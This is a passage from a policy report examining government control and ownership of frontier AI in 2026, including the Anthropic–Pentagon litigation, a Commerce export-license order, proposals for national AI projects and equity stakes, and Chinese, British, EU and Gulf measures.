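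The courts differed most sharply over free speech. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. The courts disagreed partly because Lin was judging the president's ban and the contractor boycott, while the D.C. Circuit was judging only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which is much easier to explain by the contract. Most likely, Hegseth first used the threat to get the term he wanted, and then he and Trump made the punishment far wider than the department needed because they were angry and wanted other companies to notice.

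| Measure | What it did | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| President's ban | Told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology | Lin blocked it |
| Contractor boycott | Told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic | Lin struck it down |
| Designation under the older procurement law | Kept Anthropic out of contracts for national security systems | Lin set it aside |
| Exclusion under the 2018 law | Kept Claude out of Pentagon systems and contractors' work on them | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

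Neither case is over. Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, if necessary before all its active judges. It argues that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic's supporters include the former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

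Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements about the law described different threats. The court had not decided on the rehearing request by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive. Three cases are a modest basis for a forecast, and the court could rehear the case and still reach the same result.

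### The June license order

On June 12, with both lawsuits still pending, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Officials worried that people could bypass the models' safeguards and criticized the company's conduct.

The department relied on export law, including its deemed-export rules for foreigners inside the United States. Under those rules, a "foreign person" is roughly anyone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident or a protected refugee. The order therefore covered both a bank in London and an exchange student in Boston. Read literally, it also covered any Anthropic engineers on US work visas. Leung had expected the government to use this part of export law to restrict AI researchers, but the order mainly affected customers.

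The rule was formally about foreigners, but Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, including Americans. A company that sells an online service usually knows a customer's email address and payment details but not their immigration status. Checking millions of users would take time, and each mistake could be an export violation. Allied governments also lost access to the models.

The order stretched export law in a new way. The abandoned diffusion rule would have required licenses to send the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad, but someone who types a question into Claude never receives the weights. The department itself also held that renting out computing power was not an export. Officials could answer that a model's replies may contain controlled technology, whoever owns the computer. That would be a good argument for controlling some replies, but a weaker one for requiring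 a license before a foreigner could use the model at all.

Officials let some use resume under partial permissions, then lifted the requirement entirely on June 30, after 18 days. Anthropic accepted commitments as part of the outcome. It had already agreed in 2024 to let government testers examine its models, under no publicly known threat. Promises a company makes to get its products back on sale are much better evidence of state power than that earlier agreement.

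### Which tool gave the state more power

The license order got much more out of Anthropic than the Pentagon had, and in far less time.

| | Military-use dispute | License order |
|---|---|---|
| What officials wanted | Permission for all lawful military uses | Control over foreign use of two models |
| Legal tool | Two supply-chain laws, after a threat to use the Defense Production Act | Export licensing |
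| Anthropic's response | Refused and sued | Withdrew the models and accepted commitments |
| Duration | Still in court after nine months | 18 days |
| What the state got from Anthropic | No change to the two exclusions | Both models off the market for a time, and new commitments |

The main difference was what Anthropic stood to lose. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, and the company could do without it. The effect on other customers could have hurt badly. More than a hundred of them contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and the company estimated that the measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. But the boycott, the part of the ban that reached furthest into private business, had no legal basis, and Lin stopped it within a month. Export licensing, by contrast, affected the company's sales everywhere, and the department had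 a statute to rely on.

Export law is also harder to fight in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies. Several of Anthropic's successful claims against the Pentagon relied on those rules. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, but even a win in court might not have restored Anthropic's models much sooner. Anthropic got its injunction against the Pentagon 17 days after suing. If it had sued on the day of the June order and won equally fast, it would have had its models back on June 29, one day earlier than it did by negotiating.

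Few companies could have resisted even the Pentagon. Anthropic had other customers, plenty of money, and supporters who included retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. A small defense contractor that depended on the Pentagon for most of its income would probably have signed. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

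Officials may have gained more from other companies than from Anthropic. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, and two weeks after the license order it held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI may have done both to avoid being treated as Anthropic was, but it never said it was acting out of fear, and it also had commercial reasons to want the Pentagon's business.

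The June order fits the claim that governments would seek control of AI better than the Pentagon dispute does, because it legally required Anthropic to withhold two models from foreign users unless the company had a license. In the Pentagon dispute, the government mostly used its power as a customer, and it threatened to compel Anthropic but did not do so. It wanted a change in the contract, though a developer that had to support every lawful use might also have to change its model.

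Retaliation can still be an attempt at control, since punishing one company pushes others to obey, but it is poor evidence that officials feared the technology. In the Pentagon dispute, officials wanted Claude to do more and did not think it was more dangerous than its competitors. In June, the government said it was acting because of what the models could do if someone bypassed their safeguards, which is much closer to what the early writers worried about.

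Even so, the order was a poor fit for the stated danger. An American criminal who gets around a safeguard is as dangerous as a foreign one, and export law does not cover what Americans do with a model at home. The simplest explanation is that officials used the fastest tool they had. Only ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of frontier models. Some officials may also have welcomed a chance to pressure a company that was suing them. The request to OpenAI is some evidence against this, since the administration had no comparable quarrel with OpenAI and still wanted its model held back. The motive in June remains much more uncertain than in the Pentagon case, because there is no equivalent of the emails and memoranda that those lawsuits revealed.

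Both cases involved the same company and the same administration, and the second began while the first was still in court. They may therefore reflect one bad relationship more than two separate decisions to control AI. Anthropic was unusual in refusing to give up its written limits on military use, and Trump and Hegseth had attacked it by name. It is unclear from these cases whether they would have banned Google over a similar clause, or whether another president would have settled the matter by changing suppliers.

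## Proposals for national AI projects and government shareholdings

By early December 2026 the US government was not running a project to build frontier models, and no public report showed that it had taken a stake in a company that builds them. Many had urged it to do one or the other, including a congressional commission, a senator and the head of OpenAI. The ownership claim is about what states do, so a proposal is only weak evidence for it until a government acts. The reasons people gave, mostly China for a national project and money for shareholdings, are still useful evidence of what might lead a government to act.

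### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Ten years after Bostrom's book, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bolder forecast of the same kind. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build general AI. He presented this mainly as what would happen under any administration, though he clearly thought it should happen too.

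He expected superintelligence to make the whole American arsenal obsolete, and he found it absurd that Washington would leave such a thing to a startup whose chief executive might become strong enough to overthrow the government. He expected China to try to steal the model weights and doubted that a private company could keep out a major intelligence service unless the government vetted its staff and guarded its data centers. He also expected AI research to speed up so much that someone would have to make life-or-death decisions from week to week on ambiguous evidence, which ordinary regulators could not do. He wasn't confident that a government project could either, but he trusted a military chain of command more than a group of competing startups.

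Aschenbrenner thought the project could stop short of literal nationalization. The AI companies might work for the Defense Department as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud providers. They would merge "voluntarily", a word he put in quotation marks. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The state would be running the leading project, so this would meet the ownership claim regardless of who held the shares.

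His best argument about timing was a comparison with Covid. In late February 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to see Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down, and Congress had approved spending worth more than a tenth of the economy. This shows how suddenly Congress can spend in an emergency, but it is weak evidence that the government would take ownership of AI companies. The government got its Covid vaccines largely by ordering doses in advance from private drug companies, and didn't take over any of them.

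The forecast can't be proved wrong before the end of 2028, but events in its first two years counted against it. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) compared the essay with events up to May 21, 2026. Most of its predictions about technology had held up, including the one that electric power would limit the building of data centers, but most of its political predictions had not. The labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, the democracies had formed no coalition to build AI, and export controls had loosened. Dubach argues that the predictions about technology did better because computing and energy use follow fairly regular trends, unlike elections and coalitions.

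Dubach also questioned the argument about theft, arguing that Chinese developers had narrowed the gap largely by reading papers and working out the methods themselves, which guards at an American data center cannot prevent. Aschenbrenner could point to distillation in reply. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on the answers of Anthropic's Fable, as the White House said, a secret project that kept its models from the public would have prevented that.

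Events in the summer of 2026 fit the forecast somewhat better. Anthropic's Mythos was arguably the frightening demonstration that Aschenbrenner had expected around 2026 or 2027. But the measures that followed all cost far less than a national project would, and officials did not ask Congress for the trillions of dollars he thought one would take.

Aschenbrenner, who now runs a hedge fund, still expects superintelligence soon. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*, reported that he gave investors the 2028 date in a letter of November 24. In his essay, he had predicted 2030. The letter also describes a bet on Anthropic, which is somewhat at odds with the idea that the state will soon absorb the leading labs. The two views are compatible, since defense contractors can be very profitable for their shareholders, but an investor who expected the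 government to dictate terms to Anthropic within two years would have good reason to invest elsewhere.

### The Manhattan Project recommendation and the Genesis Mission

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made a similar idea its leading recommendation. It urged Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. Congress would authorize the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would give the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, which puts its orders ahead of nearly all others in American industry.

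The US government built its own factories and laboratories for the atomic bomb project that this program was named after, whereas the commission wanted to pay private companies that already had them. The recommendation didn't specify who would decide what to build or who would get the finished model, so it left open whether the program would meet the ownership claim. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had offered no evidence that China was itself racing to build general AI. Two years after the recommendation, Congress had not created the program.

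On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department runs the mission under Darío Gil, its under secretary for science, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, coordinates the work with other agencies. The order required the department to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform, where researchers could train models and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate experiments.

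The order calls for models that specialize in scientific fields, not a general model that could compete with Claude or GPT. It came with no budget, since a president can only spend what Congress appropriates. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million for the mission, which is less than 1% of the $40 billion that OpenAI had raised in a single round that March. Also in December, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among 24 organizations that signed agreements to take part.

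The Genesis Mission therefore makes the government a funder and customer of AI, which does not even partly fulfil the ownership claim. Dubach thought it could still become something like Aschenbrenner's project. The national laboratories have supercomputers, staff with security clearances and long experience of secret work, so they would be an obvious place to start. But they lack the people who know how to train the best models, and a few hundred million dollars would not hire many.

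AI companies have encouraged the government to become a bigger customer. In a 2026 letter about "strategic compute", OpenAI wanted the government to be able to "deploy frontier AI when national security and public purpose demand it", and cited the Energy Department's experience. A government with its own reserve of computing power would depend less on the companies' data centers, but it would still need their models.

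### Alternatives to a national project

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, replied to Aschenbrenner in *Soft Nationalization* (August 2024). They agreed that national security would draw the government in, but thought it could get what it needed with much less upheaval by steadily adding rules, contracts and oversight. This approach has a lot in its favor, because a takeover would leave officials with a lawsuit, a company to run and a staff that might quit. Adding one power at a time would avoid most of that and let officials stop when they have enough.

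Events in 2026 fit the soft nationalization thesis far better than Aschenbrenner's. Officials gained influence over testing and releases, but the companies' owners did not change. But the thesis is also much easier to satisfy, because almost any new rule can pass for a step toward soft nationalization. It needs a stricter test, such as whether officials could stop a release that a company was determined to make. Only the June license order came close to passing that test.

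Another objection is that a national project could provoke a dangerous response from rivals. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, made this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) with Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, and Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the commission of 2021. If the United States began a crash program to build superintelligence first, they argued, China would be better off stopping it than waiting to see how it went. China might be permanently at America's mercy if the program succeeded, and could suffer along with everyone else if the Americans lost control of the superintelligence.

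A state that feared a rival's AI project could start by spying on it, then use cyberattacks to covertly ruin training runs, and as a last resort bomb the data centers, which would be hard to hide or defend. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the position of the great powers. They wanted the US government to accept the standoff, keep chips and model weights away from terrorists, and make more chips at home. They therefore favored treating advanced AI as a security matter and restricting access to it, but opposed a race that might lead to state ownership.

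The argument depends on rivals being able to see how close a project is to success. A missile launch is hard to mistake, but nobody knows which training run would be decisive, and a satellite can't detect a better algorithm. The argument is also more an objection to racing for dominance than to government ownership. A Chinese general who feared American superintelligence would still fear it if it belonged to OpenAI's shareholders. The objection applies to a government project in particular only because rivals would be quicker to see a military purpose in one.

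Bostrom, who made the most forceful prediction of nationalization in 2014, later proposed nearly the opposite. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he described a system in which private companies develop general AI, sell shares to investors worldwide, and operate under the laws of their home country. He compared this system with a national project like the Manhattan Project and with an international laboratory like CERN, the European physics center.

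Stock exchanges, company law and property rights already exist, so this arrangement could work even if general AI arrived within a few years, when governments might still be negotiating a treaty. Foreigners who owned part of the winning company would also have less reason to fear or sabotage it. Someone in Beijing or Lagos could share in the profits, which would be unlikely if the US government owned the AI.

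The obvious drawback is that people without savings, who are most of the world's population, would get nothing. Foreign shareholders would also have to trust the host government not to seize the company when it became most valuable, and Bostrom had predicted that governments would probably try. The proposal is compatible with that prediction because it is meant to make states less likely to take ownership, even if they want it. Its best chance of working is that a government would hesitate to confiscate the property of investors in a hundred other countries, including its allies.

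### Government stakes in AI companies

The US government already had some experience of buying shares in technology companies. In August 2025 it acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for $8.9 billion in grants, most of which it had already promised the company. Trump later boasted in an interview with TIME that the government had gained about "$60 billion", according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). But Intel was struggling and needed the money, whereas AI companies that can easily raise money from investors are in a much stronger position to refuse a government stake.

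On June 5, 2026, Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The Miami Herald's *Trump signals interest in US owning stakes in top AI labs* quotes him as saying that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner of the companies. *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) takes its title from his description of the idea later that month.

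Trump was under pressure from his own supporters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, described growing unease about AI among Trump voters and repeated attacks on AI companies from Steve Bannon's *War Room* program, which accused them of destroying jobs and concentrating power among a few unelected people. Trump had repeatedly blocked Republican bills to restrain the industry. Offering voters a share of the profits was a way to answer their complaint without regulating the industry.

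Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, a left-wing independent, had gone much further a few days earlier, arguing that the public should own half of the big AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described a more modest idea from OpenAI, a "Public Wealth Fund" to which it would donate shares, and reported that Anthropic was staying out. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) cited an early July Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted each of the leading AI companies to give 5% of its shares to American sovereign funds.

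OpenAI had commercial reasons to offer the government a share. Officials had just asked it to hold back GPT-5.6, and a government that owns part of a company has a reason to want its products on sale. No public evidence connects the offer with that request. If every leading company gave the same share, as Altman suggested, the government would have no financial reason to favor one over another, but it would have a reason to protect them all from newcomers and free models.

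Accounts conflict on whether the government discussed a stake with Anthropic. Trump said in June that he had already spoken to the companies, and some news reports said senior officials were holding preliminary discussions with both OpenAI and Anthropic. A month later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that both sides said no such talks had taken place. In the TIME interview on September 28, Trump said he would not nationalize the leading labs, but he was still undecided about a stake. Asked why the government didn't take shares in them as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Bettors had put the chance of a stake by 2029 at about even. No deal had been reached by early December.

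A 5% stake would not have given the government control of OpenAI. Shareholders exercise power mainly by voting for directors, and the owner of 5% is easy to outvote. Ordinary shares in OpenAI carry even less power than usual, because a nonprofit foundation kept the right to appoint the directors when the company reorganized in October 2025. Even Microsoft, which held about 27% after the reorganization, couldn't choose the board.

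The rights that come with a stake matter more than its size. In the Intel deal, the government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most questions. In June 2025, by contrast, it obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel as a condition of the company's sale to Nippon Steel of Japan. The share lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing certain plants. A golden share in an AI company, with a veto over the release of new models, would give officials more control than 10% of the stock on the terms of the Intel deal.

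| Terms | Government's holding | What it could decide at a leading AI company | Ownership claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| As at Intel | About 10% | Almost nothing by itself | Not met |
| As at U.S. Steel | One special share | Could veto whatever decisions the agreement lists | Partly met |
| OpenAI's reported idea | 5% | Almost nothing, unless the shares came with special rights | Not met |
| Senator Sanders's proposal | 50% | Could block most shareholder votes and win them with one ally | Met, if the shares carried ordinary votes |

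A stake could even make the government less willing to use its existing powers. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raised the problem of regulatory conflicts. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion and the government owned 5%, a safety decision that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the Treasury $5 billion. Officials might still make that decision, but the loss would give them another reason not to.

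The stake would not make Americans rich either. Five percent of a $1 trillion company is $50 billion, or about $150 per American. The half that Senator Sanders wanted would be worth about $1,500 each. These sums would grow if AI companies came to dominate the economy, the outcome that most worries people who fear for their jobs.

The public arguments for these stakes were mostly about sharing wealth and calming voters. Hardly anyone argued that the government needed shares to keep a dangerous technology safe or away from China. If Washington takes a stake in OpenAI, that alone will be little evidence for or against Bostrom's forecast. He expected governments to want the most powerful AI for themselves, but under this plan the government would receive dividends and the company would keep the AI.

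### Arguments for and against nationalization

The most detailed recent case for nationalization starts from the possibility that AI companies will fail. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed in June 2026 to list their shares, amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations. Two months later, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders published *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They pointed out that a model is very expensive to train and loses its lead within months, while Chinese and open competitors give away models that are only slightly worse. They argued that if investors decide the business will never be profitable, the government should take over the two companies and run them for the public.

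The plan would split each AI company in two. Researchers would work in something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress, and public bodies would run the data centers as they run water or electric utilities. Models would carry no advertising, and developers would train them only on licensed data. Executives and investors would get no generous payout, and the best-paid researchers would have to accept salaries closer to a civil servant's or leave.

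The plan's biggest weakness is that many of the companies' staff would probably leave. Schneier and Sanders valued the companies chiefly for these talented people, yet their pay policy would drive them to whichever private labs survived, possibly abroad. The plan also relies on Congress and the president to leave the researchers alone, in a year when the president ordered every federal agency to stop using one company's models after a contract dispute.

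Schneier and Sanders would have the government acquire companies that nobody else wanted, which is nearly the reverse of Bostrom's condition. A collapse in the companies' value would suggest that investors didn't expect a decisive advantage, so a rescue on these terms would fit the prediction of government ownership but give very little support to the reasoning behind it.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said in November 2025 that there would be no federal bailout for AI, after an OpenAI executive raised the idea of government backing for the company's borrowing. He reasoned that the United States had at least five major companies building frontier models, and that others would take the place of any that failed. That reasoning applies to the loss of one company, but not to investors abandoning all of them at once, as would happen if Schneier and Sanders are right about the economics.

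Adam Thierer objected to every form of government ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argued that markets reveal what works because companies can try different things and fail, and that public ownership would require officials to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He also thought it would endanger free speech. He wrote that general taxes and regulations can share the wealth or limit the risks without making the government an owner. He counted equity stakes as "soft" nationalization, which is nearly the opposite of how Cheng and Katzke used the term.

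The tax argument is strong against a 5% stake. The federal government already takes 21% of a corporation's taxable profits, so owning 5% of what is left would bring in about as much as raising the rate by four points. An advocate of stakes could reply that OpenAI was still losing money, and that a shareholder gains from a rising share price years before there is a profit to tax. Thierer's alternatives are less persuasive as a reply to Aschenbrenner. Taxing a company does not stop China from stealing its weights, and the argument that competition encourages innovation does not address the worries of someone who believes superintelligence is two years away.

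Some on the left wanted nationalization without waiting for a crash. The journalist Spencer Ackerman had called for the government to take over the AI companies, and many readers thought he was asking for a bailout. He corrected them in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), whose subtitle proposed paying the owners "$20 and bus fare". He called AI a weapon of mass destruction, which is closer to the language of the early forecasts than anything Trump or Senator Sanders said about shares. But he was worried about AI companies embedding themselves in the security agencies, which Aschenbrenner wanted to put in charge.

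A takeover that cheap would conflict with the Constitution, which requires the government to pay "just compensation" for private property that it takes. At a valuation of $1 trillion, a bare majority of one company would cost about $500 billion. It would cost far less after a crash, so the plan to wait for one is also the easiest to carry out legally. A president could not do it without Congress. When President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he needed authority from Congress, and he gave the mills back.

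## What other governments did

Bostrom, Hogarth and Dafoe wrote about states in general, so the American record alone can't show whether they were right. But most other governments have had little advanced AI to control, because the most capable models come from companies in the United States and China. The rest of the world pays to use those models or adapts the free ones.

### China's money and rules

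China's 2017 national plan led to a good deal of state spending. The government set up a fund of 344 billion yuan for the chip industry in 2024 and one of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion, to invest in AI in January 2025. Several cities give start-ups vouchers for computing time. Private companies also spend heavily. In February 2025 Alibaba alone promised 380 billion yuan over three years for cloud computing and AI, more than either fund.

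The state has more influence through its rules. Since August 2023, any company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could sway opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. For instance, the service must not produce calls to overthrow the socialist system.

China's rules meet the test for government control that this report applies to the United States, and they came almost three years before the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic. Their purpose was different, though, because the regulator mostly wanted to keep chatbots from producing text that the Communist Party censors everywhere else. The rules exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China, so a laboratory could train a model with dangerous hacking skills and use it internally without breaking the rules.

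### How far Beijing directs the companies

The Chinese government can block nearly anything its AI companies do, but there is much less evidence that it plans their research. Many of its measures in 2026 were meant to keep people and technology in the country. According to a Bloomberg report relayed in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), the authorities had restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since the start of the year. In September they told some executives that their spouses and children also needed permission, even for a short trip.

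정 (2026) points out in *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* that China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, university researchers and the staff of state companies. Extending this to private technology companies suggests that officials now put AI engineers in the same category. A national rule that took effect on September 15 also allows exit bans on people the authorities consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Leung had expected states to try to hold on to talent, but the American tools she discussed, such as visas and deemed-export rules, apply to foreigners, and no comparable American rule stops an OpenAI engineer from taking a holiday abroad.

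Hogarth thought political leaders might start to consider reversing foreign takeovers. In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up whose Chinese founders had moved it abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Officials also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had left the country had broken export law.

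The best-known attempt to influence how a company builds a model involved DeepSeek. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged the company to use Huawei's chips, and that it went back to Nvidia's for training after repeated technical failures. If the report is right, the officials had enough influence to get DeepSeek to try Huawei's chips, but didn't insist once the chips were clearly delaying the model.

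Successful companies have also faced scrutiny. In September 2026 the internet regulator was reportedly checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' queries to Anthropic's Claude.

The Chinese state also owns small stakes with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint a director, and another bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023. These "golden shares" resemble the American government's share in U.S. Steel, and they partly fit the claim about ownership if a company some months behind the frontier counts as a leading one. But the state seems to have wanted them mainly to supervise news and video, so they are weak evidence of what it would do with a company close to superintelligence.

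Chinese military units want the companies' models. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, a study of Chinese procurement documents, describes a request for a DeepSeek model to use with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems. The request is good evidence of military interest, but it tells us little about DeepSeek itself because anyone can download the weights without asking the company.

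### Why China lets companies give models away

The Chinese government could stop Chinese companies from publishing model weights, by law or informally. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

The releases benefit China. They put Chinese technology into software around the world, which may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and they help start-ups attract investors and staff. They also suit developers that have too few chips to serve all their users. Free models make it harder for American companies to charge high prices, which may appeal to Chinese officials who resent American chip controls.

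Webster doubts the common prediction that Beijing will stop the releases once dissidents start using the models, because anyone trying to reach many people on the Chinese internet still has to get past identity checks and surveillance. Running the best models at full capacity can also take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Webster thinks officials are more likely to change their minds if open models become good enough at hacking to threaten Chinese interests, and Kimi K3 still trailed the best closed models in hacking ability.

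In a speech on July 17, 2026, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and then for ensuring "security and controllability". Webster reads this as a sign that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two.

The Straits Times reported in early July that China's commerce ministry had held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, including open ones. Officials also raised the idea of making leaks of AI technology an offense under national security law. Two people familiar with the talks said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese interests. Mythos had also changed the Trump administration's policy that spring, so both governments moved toward tighter control within a few months because of the same model. This is good evidence for the early argument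 that rivalry would lead governments to get involved.

TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that people in the industry warned regulators about tighter controls. On October 16 the commerce and science ministries published a draft that was milder than the summer's talks had suggested. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would ban companies from exporting models trained on the most sensitive national data, or AI agents that serve defense, core government work or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Companies would need a license to export many other technologies.

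China's controls were almost the opposite of the Commerce Department's in June. A foreigner could still use any Chinese model through a website or an app. The controls would apply when a company transferred the underlying technology or installed it on servers overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

The fullest explanation of the draft is *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a post by 玉渊谭天, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. It lists three of the draft's numerical tests: more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. Biden used the same compute threshold in 2023, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would exceed the parameter threshold. But companies that publish their technology as open source would get a license automatically, and technology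 already in the public domain would not need one.

The post responded to fears that China was about to stop exporting AI, so the account that published it had good reason to sound reassuring. The account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered under a temporary measure and gone ahead with open releases and licensing abroad. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes it as saying that companies could continue their commercial work "as usual".

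An automatic license would be a small burden on a developer, but if a future model frightened officials, they could stop granting the license automatically and refuse it. The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, while analysts quoted in Global Times call such updates necessary for national security. The draft was still a proposal in late October. If it takes effect, China will clearly meet the closing claim.

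### Britain

Britain is the only other country where a leading laboratory has its headquarters (Google DeepMind, in London). In June 2023 the government chose Ian Hogarth, who five years earlier had wanted DeepMind to be independent of Google, to chair a new task force on frontier AI. The task force had an initial budget of £100 million and no legal power over companies. That November it became the AI Safety Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities with the developers' consent.

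In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute went through a similar change four months later. Officials had clearly come to treat AI as a security matter, but the British government introduced no exceptional measures with the new name.

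The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful models. But in the fall of 2026, the institute still depended on companies cooperating voluntarily, and apparently on the U.S. government allowing them to do so.

British ministers gained far more legal power over technology sales in January 2022, when a new law began requiring buyers to get approval for many deals in 17 sensitive fields, including AI. The first deal ministers blocked under the law, in July 2022, was a license that would have given a Chinese company vision-sensing technology from the University of Manchester. This is a small example of a state restricting access to research. But the law came eight years after Google bought DeepMind, and no British government tried to reverse that sale.

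### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is mainly a market regulation. Its legal basis is the EU's power to harmonize the rules of its single market, which also underlies its rules on toys and medical devices. Under the EU treaties, national security is the responsibility of each member state, and the Act exempts AI that serves only military, defense or national security purposes. The EU therefore could have done little through this law to take control of advanced AI for security reasons.

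Since August 2025, every developer of a general-purpose model sold in the EU has had to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open models. If training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The threshold is a tenth of the one Biden used. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the European threshold covered a model already in use.

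The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict a model or order it withdrawn from the market. These formal powers are greater than any the American testing program had. If the Commission ordered OpenAI to withdraw a model, that would fulfil the part of the prediction about control, even if nobody cited national security.

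Security worries played some part in the Act, since its systemic-risk duties are partly meant to prevent models from helping with weapons or escaping control. But much of the Act covers discrimination in hiring, product safety, telling people when they are talking to a machine, and similar matters. A government could want rules on all of these without considering who will have the most powerful AI.

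### State ownership in the Gulf

In the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, the state owned the main AI projects from the start. A government research institute in Abu Dhabi built the Falcon models, and the country's national security adviser chairs G42, its leading AI company. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up the AI company HUMAIN in 2025, with the crown prince as chairman. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the UAE has invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024. HUMAIN plans to spend more than $100 billion on data centers with a capacity of 2,200 megawatts.

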